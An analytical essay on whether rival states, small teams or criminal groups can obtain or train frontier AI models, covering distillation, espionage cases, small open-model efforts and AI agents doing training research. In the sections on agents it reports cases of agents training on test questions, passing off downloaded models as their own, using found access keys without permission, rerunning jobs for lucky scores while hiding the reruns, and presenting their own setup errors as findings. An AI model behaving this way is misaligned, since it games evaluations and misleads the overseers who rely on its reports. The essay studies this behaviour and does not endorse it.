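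The complaint alleges that he hid a recorder in an executive conference room, where OpenAI's staff found it on 30 September. People often discussed unpublished research, product plans and strategy there, and he had no authority to attend those meetings. *OpenAI employee who secretly recorded meetings allegedly affiliated with the Saudi government* (Moon, 2026) reports that prosecutors have since accused him of uploading files to an outside storage service and photographing confidential ones. They also allege that he was in contact with the Saudi royal family, according to CBS News' *Ex-OpenAI engineer accused of planting bug in office*.

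On 24 November, Magistrate Judge Alex Tse allowed Alfozan's release on a $1 million bond. "There is no spy story that we're talking about right now," Tse said, according to The Jerusalem Post's *Saudi ex-OpenAI engineer granted bail in alleged spying case*. The defense lawyer had argued that prosecutors admitted finding no new evidence that Alfozan was stealing trade secrets. Prosecutors answered that nobody should assume their investigation was complete, according to Bot Mutiny's *Judge Allows Release of Alfozan, Accused of Bugging OpenAI Conference Room* (2026). They then asked the court to return him to custody, and KQED's *Federal Prosecutors Want to Revoke Release of Alleged OpenAI Spy* reported that a judge would hear the request on 3 December.

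Even if every allegation is true, the case would show an attempt to collect information, not that anyone used it. Recordings of executives might reveal which research had worked. That information can be very valuable, as the announcement of o1 was to OpenAI's rivals. The recordings would contain much less about how engineers trace faults that raise no error.

Neither case shows that stolen material improved a model, and no other public case seems to either. RAND uses DeepSeek to illustrate the value of methods. DeepSeek trained competitive models with far less compute than American companies, which RAND attributes partly to DeepSeek's own innovations and partly to distillation. This is evidence that good methods can make up for missing chips, but it doesn't show whether stolen methods can do the same.

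The silence is not very reassuring, however, because a company that discovered a theft might keep quiet, and a thief certainly would. If a Chinese developer had used a stolen training trick in a model released in 2026, outsiders could probably tell only that the model was good.

### Training on a rival's answers

In distillation, a follower sends a stronger model many questions through its ordinary interface and trains its own model on the answers. This doesn't require a break-in because the stronger model's developer sells those answers, though most closed developers' terms forbid customers to use them to build competing models.

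In the original version of the technique, which Google researchers described in 2015, the smaller "student" model learns from all of the stronger "teacher" model's probabilities. For a prompt x, training reduces this quantity:

loss = −Σ P_teacher(y | x) × log P_student(y | x)

The sum runs over every possible next token y, so the student learns the probability the teacher assigned to each one. This is much more informative than a single correct answer. A customer of a closed model usually sees only the text, which is in effect one sample from those probabilities, and needs more examples to teach a student the same thing. Developers can make copying harder by showing less. OpenAI hid o1's full reasoning from users, partly for competitive reasons.

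DeepSeek published one of the clearest measurements of how much a model can gain from training on another model's outputs. It trained a 32-billion-parameter Qwen model on about 800,000 examples that its reasoning model R1 helped produce. This model scored 72.6% on a 2024 mathematics competition without any reinforcement learning in its training. A Qwen model of the same size that DeepSeek trained with large-scale reinforcement learning scored 47%. DeepSeek added that surpassing the best existing models would probably still require stronger base models and more reinforcement learning.

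Imitation worked much less well in an earlier experiment. *The False Promise of Imitating Proprietary LLMs* (Gudibande, Wallace and colleagues, 2023) describes training small open models on ChatGPT's answers. Human raters thought about 70% of the new models' answers were as good as ChatGPT's or better. But the models improved little or not at all on tests of abilities that the training examples hadn't covered, because they had mostly picked up ChatGPT's confident style. The two results are compatible if distillation mainly brings out what a base model can nearly do already. DeepSeek started with a much stronger base model and taught a narrower skill.

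In February 2026 Anthropic accused three Chinese developers of distilling its Claude models. It said they had used about 24,000 fraudulent accounts to hold more than 16 million exchanges with Claude. It attributed more than 13 million of these to MiniMax, 3.4 million to Moonshot AI and 150,000 to DeepSeek. US agencies also warned about distillation in September 2026.

These numbers are small next to the data used for pretraining. If an exchange averages 2,000 tokens, 16.5 million exchanges come to 33 billion tokens, or about a thousandth of DeepSeek-V4's training data. The exchanges could still matter a lot in post-training, which uses far fewer examples. But the number attributed to DeepSeek is low even for post-training, at less than a fifth of the examples in its own Qwen experiment. The accusation also relies on the private records of Anthropic, which competes with all three companies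 and used the episode to argue for export controls on chips. Outsiders can't easily check who was behind the accounts or what they did with the answers.

DeepSeek had already replied to a similar accusation from OpenAI. In the version of its R1 paper that *Nature* published in September 2025, DeepSeek said it hadn't deliberately trained its base model on OpenAI's outputs, but that the web pages it collected contained many answers written by OpenAI's models. Anyone who trains on recent web pages will therefore find some of this copying hard to avoid. The reply concerned an earlier model and a different accuser, so it isn't a response to Anthropic's claims.

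Epoch AI estimates that distillation can reduce the compute a follower needs several-fold. If the saving were fourfold, a follower with a tenth of the leader's compute would still have to make up a factor of 2.5 by other means. Helen Toner, a former OpenAI board member who works at the Georgetown research centre CSET, testified that other factors matter at least as much as distillation. The spending of two Chinese developers, MiniMax and Z.ai, supports her view, since they would be unlikely to spend so much of their compute on experiments if copying model outputs were enough.

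Distillation passes on a model's abilities but very little of the know-how behind them. A company that trains on Claude's answers may get a model that writes better code, but it doesn't learn how Anthropic chose its data or kept its training runs stable. The company also can't begin distilling until the stronger model is on sale.

The main exception is judgement about what makes a good answer. A strong model's answers contain thousands of examples of its developers' unwritten standards in use. Anthropic said that in some requests DeepSeek had Claude grade answers, so that the grades could serve as rewards in reinforcement learning. If so, DeepSeek was getting some of that judgement without hiring the people who had it. This would help it build training environments, one of the parts of the work that companies publish least about.

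### What criminals could use, and what they could sell

RAND thinks most frontier developers may already have many of the basic protections against the two weakest levels of attacker. The best criminal hacking groups, which are at the third level, might well steal something from a company with only those protections.

Model weights would be the most useful thing for a small group to steal. The group could run the model on a few servers and remove its safeguards with a little more training, without knowing how to train a model from scratch. But it can already download open-weight models that are three to eight months behind the best closed ones, so a successful theft would gain it less than a year.

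A secret pretraining method would be almost useless to the group itself, which has no cluster to run it on. The methods that save the most compute may also do little in small runs. Brass-Gershovich and colleagues warn that post-training techniques, by contrast, are relatively cheap to apply, so a small team or even one person could use them to strengthen a model that is already public.

Distillation is just as cheap. In early 2025, a team led by Stanford researchers trained a Qwen model on only 1,000 problems, with worked reasoning from one of Google's Gemini models. The training took 26 minutes on 16 chips, and the result beat an early version of o1 by up to 27% on competition mathematics. The Qwen model must already have had most of this ability, because 1,000 problems are too few to teach that much mathematics. A criminal group could do the same for a skill it wanted, if the stronger model's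 developer didn't notice what the questions had in common. The group would have a better tool for that one purpose but would be no more able to build a frontier model.

RAND points out that a thief who can't use a method could still pass it on or sell it to someone with more resources. Criminals could therefore help spread know-how even though they can't use most of it themselves. The most capable states can do their own stealing, so the more likely buyers are states or companies that have chips and engineers but no strong intelligence service.

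Such a sale would be awkward for a reason the economist Kenneth Arrow described in 1962. A buyer can't tell what a piece of information is worth without seeing it, and once the buyer has seen it, they no longer need to pay for it. Weights avoid much of this problem because the seller can let the buyer test the model before handing over the file. A training method can't be demonstrated this way, so the buyer would have to take the seller's word or pay for test runs, perhaps large ones. The seller would also have to hurry, because another developer might soon publish the same idea. A state without experienced engineers would find it hardest to tell whether it was buying a breakthrough or one of the many ideas a leading company had tried and dropped.

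## Can small firms and criminal groups train frontier models?

A small group that can't buy or steal a leading company's methods can still use everything that other developers publish. Lawful small teams are the best test of what a small group can do with published work, because they can also hire openly, rent chips and ask for advice. Criminal groups have fewer ways to learn, but they may have less reason to train a model.

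### Three small teams and their models

Ai2, an American nonprofit, trains its Olmo models from scratch and publishes the data, code and intermediate checkpoints. *Olmo 3* (Ettinger, Bertsch et al., 2025) lists 30 core contributors. The largest model, with 32 billion parameters, took 56 days from the start of training to the evaluation of its first reasoning version, on up to 1,024 chips. At $2 per chip-hour, that comes to $2.75 million. This excludes the research on models of 7 billion parameters or fewer, where the team developed the recipe it then quickly applied to the larger one.

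Ai2 continued the reinforcement learning for three more weeks to make Olmo 3.1. This version scored higher than Alibaba's Qwen 3 model of the same size on a 2025 mathematics competition (78.1% to 70.9%), but lower on a set of hard science questions (57.5% to 67.3%). The Qwen model was more than seven months old by then and wasn't the largest in its family. Olmo's pretraining took about 1.1 × 10²⁴ operations, roughly a sixtieth of the speculative estimate for GPT-5. Ai2 used about a sixth as much training data as Alibaba, though Epoch AI points out that Ai2's methods included distillation, so it benefited from other companies' models.

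Prime Intellect, a start-up that provides computing power and training software, built its model INTELLECT-3 by post-training a base model that Z.ai had already pretrained and published. The paper *INTELLECT-3* (Senghaas, Obeid and colleagues, 2025), which has 22 authors, reports that the post-training used up to 512 chips. It also reports that the model beat Z.ai's own finished version of the same base model by 8% on a coding test. In competition mathematics, the model matched Z.ai's newer GLM-4.6, which is more than three times as large.

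Their work also helps show how hard it is to build good tasks for reinforcement learning, which the older training reports don't settle. The team sorted tasks by how often the model solved them, adjusted the mixture as the model improved, and threw out attempts at tasks it always or never solved. The team then published the tasks and the software. For mathematics and coding, at least, a small team could build tasks well enough to get better results than the base model's developer.

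Arcee AI is the most ambitious of the three. Its *The Trinity Manifesto* criticizes most American work on open models as "polishing other people's checkpoints", and Arcee itself did this kind of work until 2025. In January 2026 it released Trinity Large, a model with 400 billion parameters that it had trained from scratch. Lucas Atkins, the company's technology chief, said in an interview for Interconnects' *Arcee AI goes all in on open models* that 13 people worked on it every day. Arcee puts the cost of the six-month effort at $20 million, including salaries, data and the smaller models that came first. This was a large financial risk, because the company had raised just under $50 million in total, according to VentureBeat.

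A reasoning version followed in April. VentureBeat reported that it scored 63.2% on SWE-bench Verified, a test of fixing real software bugs, against 75.6% for Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6. Anthropic's models had reached scores like Trinity's in the first half of 2025, so Arcee was roughly a year behind in coding. The gap was much smaller on PinchBench, a test of agent tasks, where Trinity scored 91.9 and Opus 4.6 scored 93.3.

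| | Olmo 3 | INTELLECT-3 | Trinity Large |
|---|---|---|---|
| Release | November 2025 | November 2025 | January 2026 |
| People | 30 core contributors | 22 authors | 13 full-time at Arcee, plus two partner companies |
| Parameters | 32 billion | 106 billion | 400 billion |
| Trained from scratch | Yes | No | Yes |
| Chips | Up to 1,024 H100s | Up to 512 H200s | 2,048 B300s |
| Published cost | $2.75 million, without research | None | $20 million, all in |
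| Level reached | Near Qwen 3 of the same size | Level with GLM-4.6 in competition mathematics | About a year behind the best closed models in coding |

### Where the teams got their know-how

None of these teams relied on papers alone. Like the laser builders, Ai2 talked to people who had already done the work. In *OLMo* (2024), the report on its first model, Ai2 thanked the company MosaicML for sharing its experience of splitting a model across chips and for building the code that Ai2 started from. It also thanked Julien Launay, one of the main developers of Falcon-180B.

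Ai2 then kept most of its base-model team together. *2 OLMo 2 Furious* (2025), the report on the second generation, credits 18 people with building the base model, and 15 of them are also listed as authors on *Olmo 3*. Communal tacit knowledge can build up in a team like this.

Ai2's tests suggest how much skill mattered. They compare Olmo 3 with Apertus, the Swiss national model, which took nearly six times as much training compute. Before post-training, Olmo scored 61.9 in mathematics against 39.7 for Apertus, and 39.7 in coding against 23.3. The gap was smaller on general questions, 79.8 against 75.0. Olmo did better with less compute, so compute can't explain its lead. Skill is only part of the explanation, since Ai2 chose the tests and the Swiss team was trying to cover more than a thousand languages.

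Arcee had much less experience, and said it "had never pretrained anything remotely like this before". According to DatologyAI, a start-up that prepares training data, Arcee went from its first model, with 4.5 billion parameters, to the reasoning version of Trinity Large in nine months. DatologyAI supplied all the pretraining data, including more than 8 trillion tokens of artificially generated text, and Prime Intellect managed the cluster. *Arcee Trinity Large Technical Report* (Sirovatka, Jaghouar and colleagues, 2026) lists seven authors from Prime Intellect, all of whom had also worked on INTELLECT-3. Arcee could therefore buy help with both data and clusters, two of the things that newcomers find hardest.

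Arcee's staff spent about two months choosing methods for the model's design from published research. They preferred methods that another developer had already used or that a reputable team had tested well. For example, they chose the Muon optimiser largely because Moonshot AI had just trained Kimi K2 with it. They left out two other promising methods so that there would be fewer possible causes if the run went wrong. They also tried a new published method of dividing text into tokens. It shortened English text by about 29%, but they couldn't reproduce the improvement in the model itself.

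Nathan Lambert, who conducted the interview and has worked on Olmo, thought a serious effort needs about 13 people even when another company prepares the data. Hugging Face guessed two or three, but only for pretraining a less ambitious model.

### Know-how and money at Arcee

Training Trinity Large raised a problem that its smaller predecessors had not. Most of its layers have 256 small sub-networks, called experts, and each token goes to only four of them. Some experts can end up with most of the tokens while others learn almost nothing. DeepSeek had published a way to prevent this, which gives each expert a bias that raises or lowers its chance of receiving tokens. After every step, the bias goes up by a fixed amount if the expert received fewer tokens than average, and down by the same amount if it received more.

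This worked in Arcee's two smaller models of the same type, which had 128 experts. The large run looked just as healthy until about a trillion tokens, when the balance between the experts collapsed. The team suspected that the biases kept jumping around their ideal values because every correction was the same size. It replaced the fixed correction with this one:

Δb = λ × tanh(κ × (n̄ − n) / n̄)

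Here n is the number of tokens the expert received, n̄ is the average, and λ and κ are constants. The correction shrinks to zero as n approaches n̄, and the tanh limits its size when n is far from n̄. The team also smoothed the corrections over several steps. The final run had no loss spikes, but the team used other remedies too, so it is uncertain how much this one helped. Atkins said the bad period lasted only the first ten days.

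The chips caused other delays. Arcee's B300s were so new that early versions of the training software didn't fully support them, while later versions ran more slowly. The engineers tried one version after another until they found one that worked well. In the conference talk *Trinity Large & torchtitan*, Sirovatka (2026) described losing 10% of training speed to a software upgrade. Repeated chip faults became less common only as new firmware arrived.

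These problems took skill and days or weeks to solve, but lack of money limited Arcee more. It had normally worked with 64 chips, took a long time to find a large cluster it could use, and could afford only one big run. It aimed to match a base model that Z.ai had released in July 2025, but knew its own would take six months, so it expected from the start to be behind. Atkins also wanted to go from about ten reinforcement learning environments to a hundred, which he thought would bring the biggest gains, but building and using them takes labour and chips as well as know-how.

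Pretraining Arcee's Trinity took about 1.3 × 10²⁴ operations, less than a quarter of the estimate for Moonshot's Kimi K2.5, which came out the same month. GPT-5 had taken about 50 times as much compute as Trinity. Moonshot's results suggest that better know-how would have brought Arcee closer to the frontier, but it's hard to believe that any skill could have made up for a 50-fold difference.

These three teams also all succeeded, and a start-up that spent its money on a failed run would have little reason to publish a long report about it. The cases prove that a small team with $20 million and good partners can train a strong model from scratch, but they don't show how often such a team would fail.

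### Falling costs and a moving frontier

Small teams can train better models each year because chips get cheaper and methods improve. In *Increased Compute Efficiency and the Diffusion of AI Capabilities*, Pilz, Heim and Brown (2025) distinguish two effects of this trend. The access effect is that more people can afford to train a model with a given capability. The performance effect is that everyone, including the richest developers, gets a better model for the same money. A new capability therefore appears first at the companies that spend most on compute and later reaches smaller ones and eventually individuals, but by then the biggest spenders have more capable models.

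In image recognition, for example, training a model to 93% accuracy on a standard test cost more than $1,000 in 2017 and about $5 in 2021. Language models are more expensive, but a rough calculation gives an idea of the pace. Pilz and colleagues cite an estimate that chips double in performance per dollar about every two years. If better methods also halve the compute needed every eight months, as Ho and colleagues estimated, the two rates add up:

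1/24 + 1/8 = 1/6

The cost of a given capability then halves every six months. Training Olmo 3 cost about $2.5 million per 10²⁴ operations, and at that price GPT-5's estimated training compute would cost about $165 million. A group with $1 million would have to wait almost four years before it could afford to train a model that matched GPT-5. But it could have downloaded Kimi K2.5, which was about as capable, five months after GPT-5 came out.

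Moonshot reached that level with far less compute, perhaps with some help from distillation. A group that could do the same would need about $15 million at Olmo's prices, or $1 million if it waited two years for costs to fall. In this example, Moonshot's methods therefore save as much as nearly two years of falling costs would. These figures are very rough and exclude salaries, which don't fall when chips get cheaper.

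The basic model used by Pilz and colleagues assumes that everyone gets new methods at the same time, which leaves out secret and tacit knowledge. It also assumes that people can use only the AI models they train themselves. Pilz and colleagues discuss both assumptions as limitations. Big companies keep some of their advances private, so others reach a given capability later than the basic model implies. But when a company publishes an AI model's weights, its capabilities spread at once and nobody can take them back.

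They also expect the leaders' advantage to shrink wherever further improvement stops being useful. This may be true of a lot of fraud, because once a model can write a convincing message in the victim's language, a better model adds little. Hacking is different because the attacker's tools have to beat whatever the defender is using.

### What criminals sell as their own models

Sellers on criminal forums have advertised chatbots for hackers and fraudsters since 2023. The best known was WormGPT, which reportedly ran on GPT-J, an open model that was already two years old. Others have reused the name. In June 2025 the security company Cato Networks reported that two later versions were built on existing models, one on xAI's Grok and the other on Mixtral, an open-weight model from the French company Mistral. In February 2026 Google's threat researchers found that Xanthorox, which its seller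 had presented as a custom model, relied on existing commercial products, including Google's Gemini.

The well-documented products are other people's models, renamed and sometimes modified. A buyer can't easily tell, and the seller can charge more by claiming to have built the model. No criminal or terrorist group is widely known to have tried to pretrain a large model.

The lack of reports is weak evidence, because security companies mostly study what criminals sell or use in attacks. They would probably miss a training run that failed. They could also miss one that succeeded, if the group kept the model to itself.

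If criminals really haven't tried to train frontier models, they might lack the know-how, the chips or any reason to bother. In October 2025 the researcher Andrej Karpathy released nanochat, free code that trains a simple chatbot from scratch for about $100. Neither cost nor know-how would stop a criminal from using it, but there is no need to, because anyone can download many far better models. The same lack of need could explain why criminals don't train large models, as long as open-weight models are only three to eight months behind the best closed ones. We therefore can't infer from their behaviour that they would fail if they tried.

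### How far a typical criminal group is from a training run

Zhang's taxonomy of possible attackers grades their knowledge on five levels, from no relevant knowledge to intuitive mastery. People at the three middle levels can follow a protocol, plan an approach, or carry out the work and fix problems on their own. Zhang based the levels partly on Collins's kinds of tacit knowledge and on Ben Ouagrham-Gormley's distinction between experts and people who know the theory but have never built a weapon.

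The scale applies to weapons and hacking, however. A biologist could be on the top step without knowing how to restart a crashed training run. Zhang rates skill with AI on a separate scale, and puts fine-tuning a model and pretraining one on the same step, the fourth of five. This makes pretraining look closer to fine-tuning than it is. The Stanford team fine-tuned its reasoning model in under half an hour, while Arcee needed 33 days on 2,048 chips to pretrain Trinity Large.

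Other parts of the taxonomy do separate the two. Zhang puts frontier pretraining in the top funding category, above $10 million, and thinks sustained frontier research takes an organisation of at least 100 people. One example in the taxonomy is a group of five profit-seeking criminals who have between $50,000 and $1 million, can build tools around a model but can't alter its weights, and plan no more than a week ahead. Terrorists usually have even less to spend. Zhang cites a study of 40 terrorist plots in Western Europe, nearly all of which cost less than $50,000.

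Judging by Arcee and Ai2, training a model roughly a year behind the frontier probably takes fewer than 100 people, though staying at the frontier may take about that many. But even Arcee had several times as many people as Zhang's criminal group, at least 20 times as much money, and six months to work. Such a group would be so short of people, money and time that its lack of know-how would hardly matter.

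### What would still stop criminals if chips were cheap

We know how the ransomware gang Conti, one of the larger criminal organisations, employed people because someone leaked its internal messages in early 2022. The gang paid salaries to dozens of people, and its recruiters searched ordinary job sites. Some employees apparently didn't know whom they were working for. Criminals can therefore hire programmers and keep them working on a shared product.

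Experienced training engineers would be harder to get. There are far fewer of them, and the leading companies already pay them very well for work that carries no risk of prison. Cheap chips would gradually ease this shortage, because more people could gain experience on large clusters and a gang could let its own programmers learn by trial and error.

Secrecy might hinder a criminal group training a model less than it hindered Aum Shinrikyo's laboratories. A front company could advertise for staff, rent a cluster and, as Arcee did, pay companies like DatologyAI and Prime Intellect for help. Most of the staff wouldn't need to know what the model was for. The company would still have to pass the checks that cloud providers and partners make on customers, and explain where its money came from.

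Turnover would remain a problem no matter how cheap chips were. Conti's leaked messages show that staff left often, and the gang shut down about three months after the leak. A training team can lose much of its know-how when one person leaves, and an arrest or a quarrel over money could remove several people at once. Ai2 kept 15 of 18 people from one model to the next, which would be very hard for a gang to match.

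The long wait without income would be shorter but would not disappear. By one estimate, Conti's victims paid it around $180 million in 2021, enough to repeat Arcee's whole effort nine times. But even with free chips, training a model would probably lose the gang money, because its programmers could instead spend the six months it would take earning money from new attacks, and rivals could soon download a model just as good.

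Cheap compute would therefore remove the largest obstacle and weaken several others. The main obstacles left would be the difficulty of keeping a team together and the lack of a good reason to start.

### Groups with a great deal of money or a state's protection

A few criminal organisations are so rich that the usual arguments about money don't apply to them. By Zhang's figures, Aum Shinrikyo spent about $69 million in today's money on its sarin programme, more than three times what Arcee spent on its models. In October 2025 American prosecutors charged Chen Zhi, the chairman of Cambodia's Prince Group, with running a fraud network, and moved to confiscate bitcoin worth about $15 billion. The company denies the allegations. If the allegations are true, the network could have paid for hundreds of efforts like Arcee's.

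Prosecutors also allege that the network laundered money through large cryptocurrency mines. If so, it would have had people who could buy, power and cool thousands of machines. That experience would be useful for training, but mining is much easier because each machine works independently, so the rest keep running when one breaks. Miners also use different chips, so the network would have needed new hardware as well as new skills.

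However, a fraud network has little use for its own frontier model, because it mainly needs fluent messages in many languages, which free models already write well. A group that specialised in hacking would be a likelier candidate to train one, because it would gain more from having a better model than its targets have.

State protection would help a criminal group keep its work secret and retain its staff. A gang that doesn't fear the local police can run an office for years, and in a country like Russia it could recruit from companies that have trained large models. But it would still have trouble getting chips if the country was under export controls. If the government supplied the chips and engineers, the result would be a state project that employed criminals. Protection can also end suddenly. Chen had advised Cambodia's prime ministers, yet Cambodian authorities arrested him in January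 2026 and sent him to China.

### Evidence from failures and seized servers

For lawful teams, the most useful missing evidence is about failure. A funder could give several groups of good engineers who had never worked on a large run the same public recipes and a few thousand chips, and give half of the groups help from companies like Arcee's partners. If the groups without help usually wasted most of their compute, know-how would be a serious barrier even for well-funded small teams. If they lost only a couple of weeks, as Arcee did, lack of money would better explain what holds small teams back.

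Police could learn more about criminals from the servers they seize. Comparing a chatbot's weights with those of public models would usually show whether the seller had built on one, and training logs would show failed attempts that nobody advertised. Interviews with former members of criminal groups would also help, as they did with Aum. Cloud providers could check how many of their largest customers later turned out to be fronts.

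The supply of open-weight models may provide another test of why rich hacking groups don't train their own. VentureBeat reported in April 2026 that some Chinese developers were turning towards closed models, but on 4 November 2026 Moonshot still released the weights of Kimi K3.1 Pro, the best open-weight model in Raschka's comparison. If the best free models fell several years behind, these groups would have a real reason to train their own. If they still didn't, lack of need would no longer explain it, and a shortage of chips or know-how would be a much more likely reason.

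## Can AI systems supply the missing expertise?

A group that can't hire or keep experienced engineers might instead use AI agents, which are models that can run software and work through long tasks with little supervision. Rivals can't hire agents away, and a group that runs an open-weight model on its own machines doesn't have to tell anyone what the project is for. If agents were good enough at training work, know-how would stop being a barrier for anyone with enough chips, including governments with no AI industry.

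### What an agent could do for a newcomer

The simplest way to use an AI system is to ask it questions. Collins's laser builders had to telephone someone because the papers left out things like the length of a wire. Someone training a model today can show an agent a strange error message and get an answer based on a huge number of papers, code repositories and forum posts. Those sources contain a lot of relational tacit knowledge, because engineers have complained online about many of the things that papers leave out.

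Agents can also write and repair training code, and monitor a run overnight. The most ambitious use is research. The agent proposes a change, trains a small model with it and keeps the change if the result improves. A team could run far more experiments this way than by hand, although the lessons would be recorded in the agent's notes rather than learned by the team.

How much of this a newcomer's agent can do well depends on what other people have published.

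| Area | What an agent can learn from public text | What it would still lack |
|---|---|---|
| Keeping a cluster running | Recovery tools, common errors and their usual causes | Records of faults that appear only on large clusters |
| Splitting a model across chips | Open frameworks and fixes for known bugs | Checkpoints from a similar model to compare with |
| Choosing data | Open datasets and general advice | The leaders' mixtures, and tests at full size |
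| Treating loss spikes | Remedies that worked for published designs | Evidence about a new design |
| Predicting large runs | Scaling laws and μP | Results of the leaders' failed runs |
| Building reinforcement learning environments | Open tasks and the software to run them | The leaders' private tasks and their standards for a good one |

An AI agent can learn some of what it takes to handle cluster faults by reading. For example, *SCOUT* (2026), a paper on locating failures, explains that restarting the program often clears a software fault, while a hardware fault means replacing, repairing or excluding the machine. But an agent couldn't have foreseen the storage problem in the Korean run that *From Detection to Recovery* describes, because small tests gave no sign of it. Once the problem appeared, an agent with access to all five companies' measurements might have found the cause faster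 than their staff did.

### Post-training a small model in ten hours

*PostTrainBench* (2026) is the main public test of whether agents can train models. It gives an agent one H100 chip and ten hours to make a small base model as good as possible at one benchmark. The test uses four base models, with up to 4 billion parameters, and seven benchmarks covering mathematics, science, coding, health advice, open-ended chat and function calling (calling other programs correctly).

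The scores below are weighted averages. All but the March result come from *TrainExplorer* (2026), which introduced the system in the second-to-last row. Codex and Claude Code are the tools the models worked through.

| Who did the post-training | Score |
|---|---|
| Nobody (the base models) | 7.5 |
| GPT-5.4 in Codex | 19.0 |
| Best agent in March 2026 | 23.2 |
| GPT-5.4 with AutoTrainess | 26.9 |
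| GLM-5.2 in Claude Code | 31.7 |
| Claude Opus 4.8 in Claude Code | 32.9 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol in Codex | 36.2 |
| GLM-5.2 with TrainExplorer | 39.0 |
| The models' own developers | 51.1 |

In March, the best agent closed about 36% of the gap between the base models and the developers' finished versions. By November, the best agent closed 72%. GPT-5.6 Sol beat the developers' versions at function calling, 94 to 85, but that benchmark has the lowest weight, so it does little to raise the average. In competition mathematics, GPT-5.6 Sol scored only 7.5, against 29.2 for the developers' versions.

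The comparison with the developers is rough. The agents had to finish in ten hours on one chip, a limit the developers didn't have. But the developers were also making general assistants, while each agent only had to do well on one benchmark.

Two of the systems in the table show that written expertise helps agents. *AutoTrainess* (2026) gives an agent structured tools that incorporate human training experience, which raised GPT-5.4's score by almost eight points. TrainExplorer gives its agents a library of more than 300 papers and requires them to change one part of the training at a time, as Hugging Face's engineers do in their ablations. In tests on one base model, the score fell from 37.8 to 32.5 without the library-based planning, and to 34.2 without the single-change rule. If public papers and a few good habits help this much, a leading company's private records might help much more.

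The agents also cheated. *PostTrainBench* reports that some trained on the test questions, submitted a finished model they had downloaded as their own work, or used, without permission, access keys they had found. An experienced engineer would probably be suspicious of a sudden jump in the score, but a beginner might welcome it.

None of this involves a cluster. Ten chip-hours is about a two-millionth of what Meta used in the 54 documented days of Llama 3's training. *ParetoRSI-Gym* (2026) is similarly small and has agents choose training data over five rounds of at most 15 million tokens each. DeepSeek-V4's training data was more than 400,000 times larger than all five rounds combined. These tests are good evidence about fine-tuning, which a criminal group might want to do, but hardly any evidence about frontier pretraining.

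### From tuning a run to inventing a method

Agents have also improved small pretraining runs. In March 2026 Andrej Karpathy released autoresearch, in which an agent edits the training code of a small language model, trains it for five minutes on one chip and keeps the edit if the model improves. He reported that about two days of this produced about 20 useful changes. Together they cut the time needed to train a model to the level of GPT-2, a 2019 model, from 2.02 hours to 1.80, and they also worked on a model with twice as many layers.

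*FML-bench* (2026) compared six research agents on 18 machine learning tasks and found that this kind of simple loop did about as well as a search that kept several lines of work open. But the loop finds whatever helps the small model, which may not help a larger one. For example, an agent that had run only Argonne's small-batch test would have kept the wrong optimiser.

Inventing a method is harder. *Can AI automate AI R&D yet?* (Owen and Bye, 2026) reports a test in which Epoch AI gave 3,000 GPU-hours each to Anthropic's Fable 5 and OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol. Each agent had to develop a new post-training technique that improved on a strong baseline as much as SDPO, a recent human invention in which a model teaches itself from its earlier mistakes. The agents had no internet access, and neither had seen the SDPO paper.

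Fable 5's technique didn't improve performance. Sol's achieved 35% of SDPO's gain on a generous reading, but only 15% after accounting for how much it slowed training. Even this small gain seems to have come from methods Sol already had access to. Both agents repeated nearly identical training runs to get a better score by luck, which Fable 5 described in its working notes as "purely to fish for better checkpoints". Sol's write-up didn't mention its reruns.

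Two newer models that Epoch AI tested, GPT-6 Astra and Fable 5.1, had probably seen the SDPO paper in training, and in a separate trial Epoch AI gave Fable 5 the full text. Astra got the best score by partly rebuilding the method from memory, while Fable 5.1 tried to rebuild it but gave up after several bad results. None of the three matched the original result. This is the closest AI parallel to Collins's finding about lasers, since the agents had the written instructions and still couldn't reproduce the published result. The test covered only one paper, though, and Owen and Bye add that recent models do far better than those of a year earlier.

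In *We tried to automate Epoch* (Hong, Burnham and Bye, 2026), the same organisation gave six models tasks from its own work, such as planning research and designing charts, and graded the results as it would an employee's. The two best models, Fable 5.1 and GPT-6 Astra, met 65% of the criteria on average. In one pilot experiment, GPT-6 Astra set the limit on answer length too low for the models it was testing, so 22% of the runs returned no answer. It then presented these failures as an important finding about the models. Someone also has to recognise this kind of mistake in a training run, where a wrong setting can make a good idea look like a bad one.

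*How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?* (Hong, 2026) repeated the exercise in November with newer models. None of the six models met the standard for employees, not even Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra, which led Epoch AI's capabilities index. In the research tasks, the models reused existing ideas, relied on their first attempts and had trouble picking out the most important results. They also preferred their own work to better work by people. Two Claude models did reach a contractor's level at analysing a data centre.

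These weaknesses matter less to a follower than to a leader. A state that wants to reproduce last year's models needs existing ideas, so an agent that reuses them is useful. Relying on a first attempt is more dangerous, because a failure at full scale can cost millions of dollars. The test involved no large training run, so it provides evidence about agents' judgement but little about how they would manage a cluster.

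### Watching for trouble

Noticing that a training run is going wrong seems to be the hardest know-how to write down. *Reading the Tea Leaves, Again* (2026) tested whether language models can do this from a run's measurements. It used 300 training runs, 100 of which had failed, for example because the loss jumped and never recovered. The score is the chance that a model rates a randomly chosen failing run as riskier than a randomly chosen healthy one, so guessing scores 0.5 and perfect prediction scores 1. With a warning time equal to a tenth of the run's budget, GPT-5.6 Sol scored 0.67. Boosted trees, a much simpler statistical method, scored 0.65, and the margins of error overlap almost completely.

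A strong general model had some ability to predict failures, but apparently no more than a small program trained on past runs. Experienced companies have many more past runs for training such a program than newcomers do.

OpenAI's internal figures look much better. The company estimates that its agents succeed at 79% of the work of monitoring training runs, according to EconoTimes' *OpenAI Finds Coding Agents’ Estimated Success Rates Vary by Task* (2026). The two results needn't conflict. Monitoring includes a lot of routine work, such as checking that a job is still running, and many problems are obvious once they have happened but harder to predict. OpenAI's agents may also have access to internal records that the published test couldn't provide.

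### Agents inside OpenAI

OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (September 2026) is the most detailed account of agent use at a company that trains frontier models. By mid-August, OpenAI's research organisation was using 3.1 agent-workdays, each defined as eight hours of running time, for every human workday. This figure measures how long the agents ran, not how much they achieved.

OpenAI sorted the agents' work using Epoch AI's list of more than sixty research tasks, which includes monitoring runs and keeping clusters healthy. Between January and August, use of agents grew in every category, with notable increases in monitoring and technical help. High-level planning remained a tiny share of their use.

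The changes in how people get help are more relevant to tacit knowledge. Several teams at OpenAI held office hours where researchers could bring a broken experiment. Attendance fell during 2026, and one team stopped holding the sessions. Posts in one of the main technical support channels also fell. In the laser study, know-how passed between people through this sort of conversation, and at OpenAI some of it now seems to pass through agents.

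OpenAI published a follow-up in November. EconoTimes reports that in October, agents working without human help finished 46% of tasks that would take a person two to four hours, up from 23% in March. For tasks of four to eight hours, the figure rose from 13% to 35%. Success rates varied a lot by type of work, and the rate was only 25% for writing the code that runs finished models for users.

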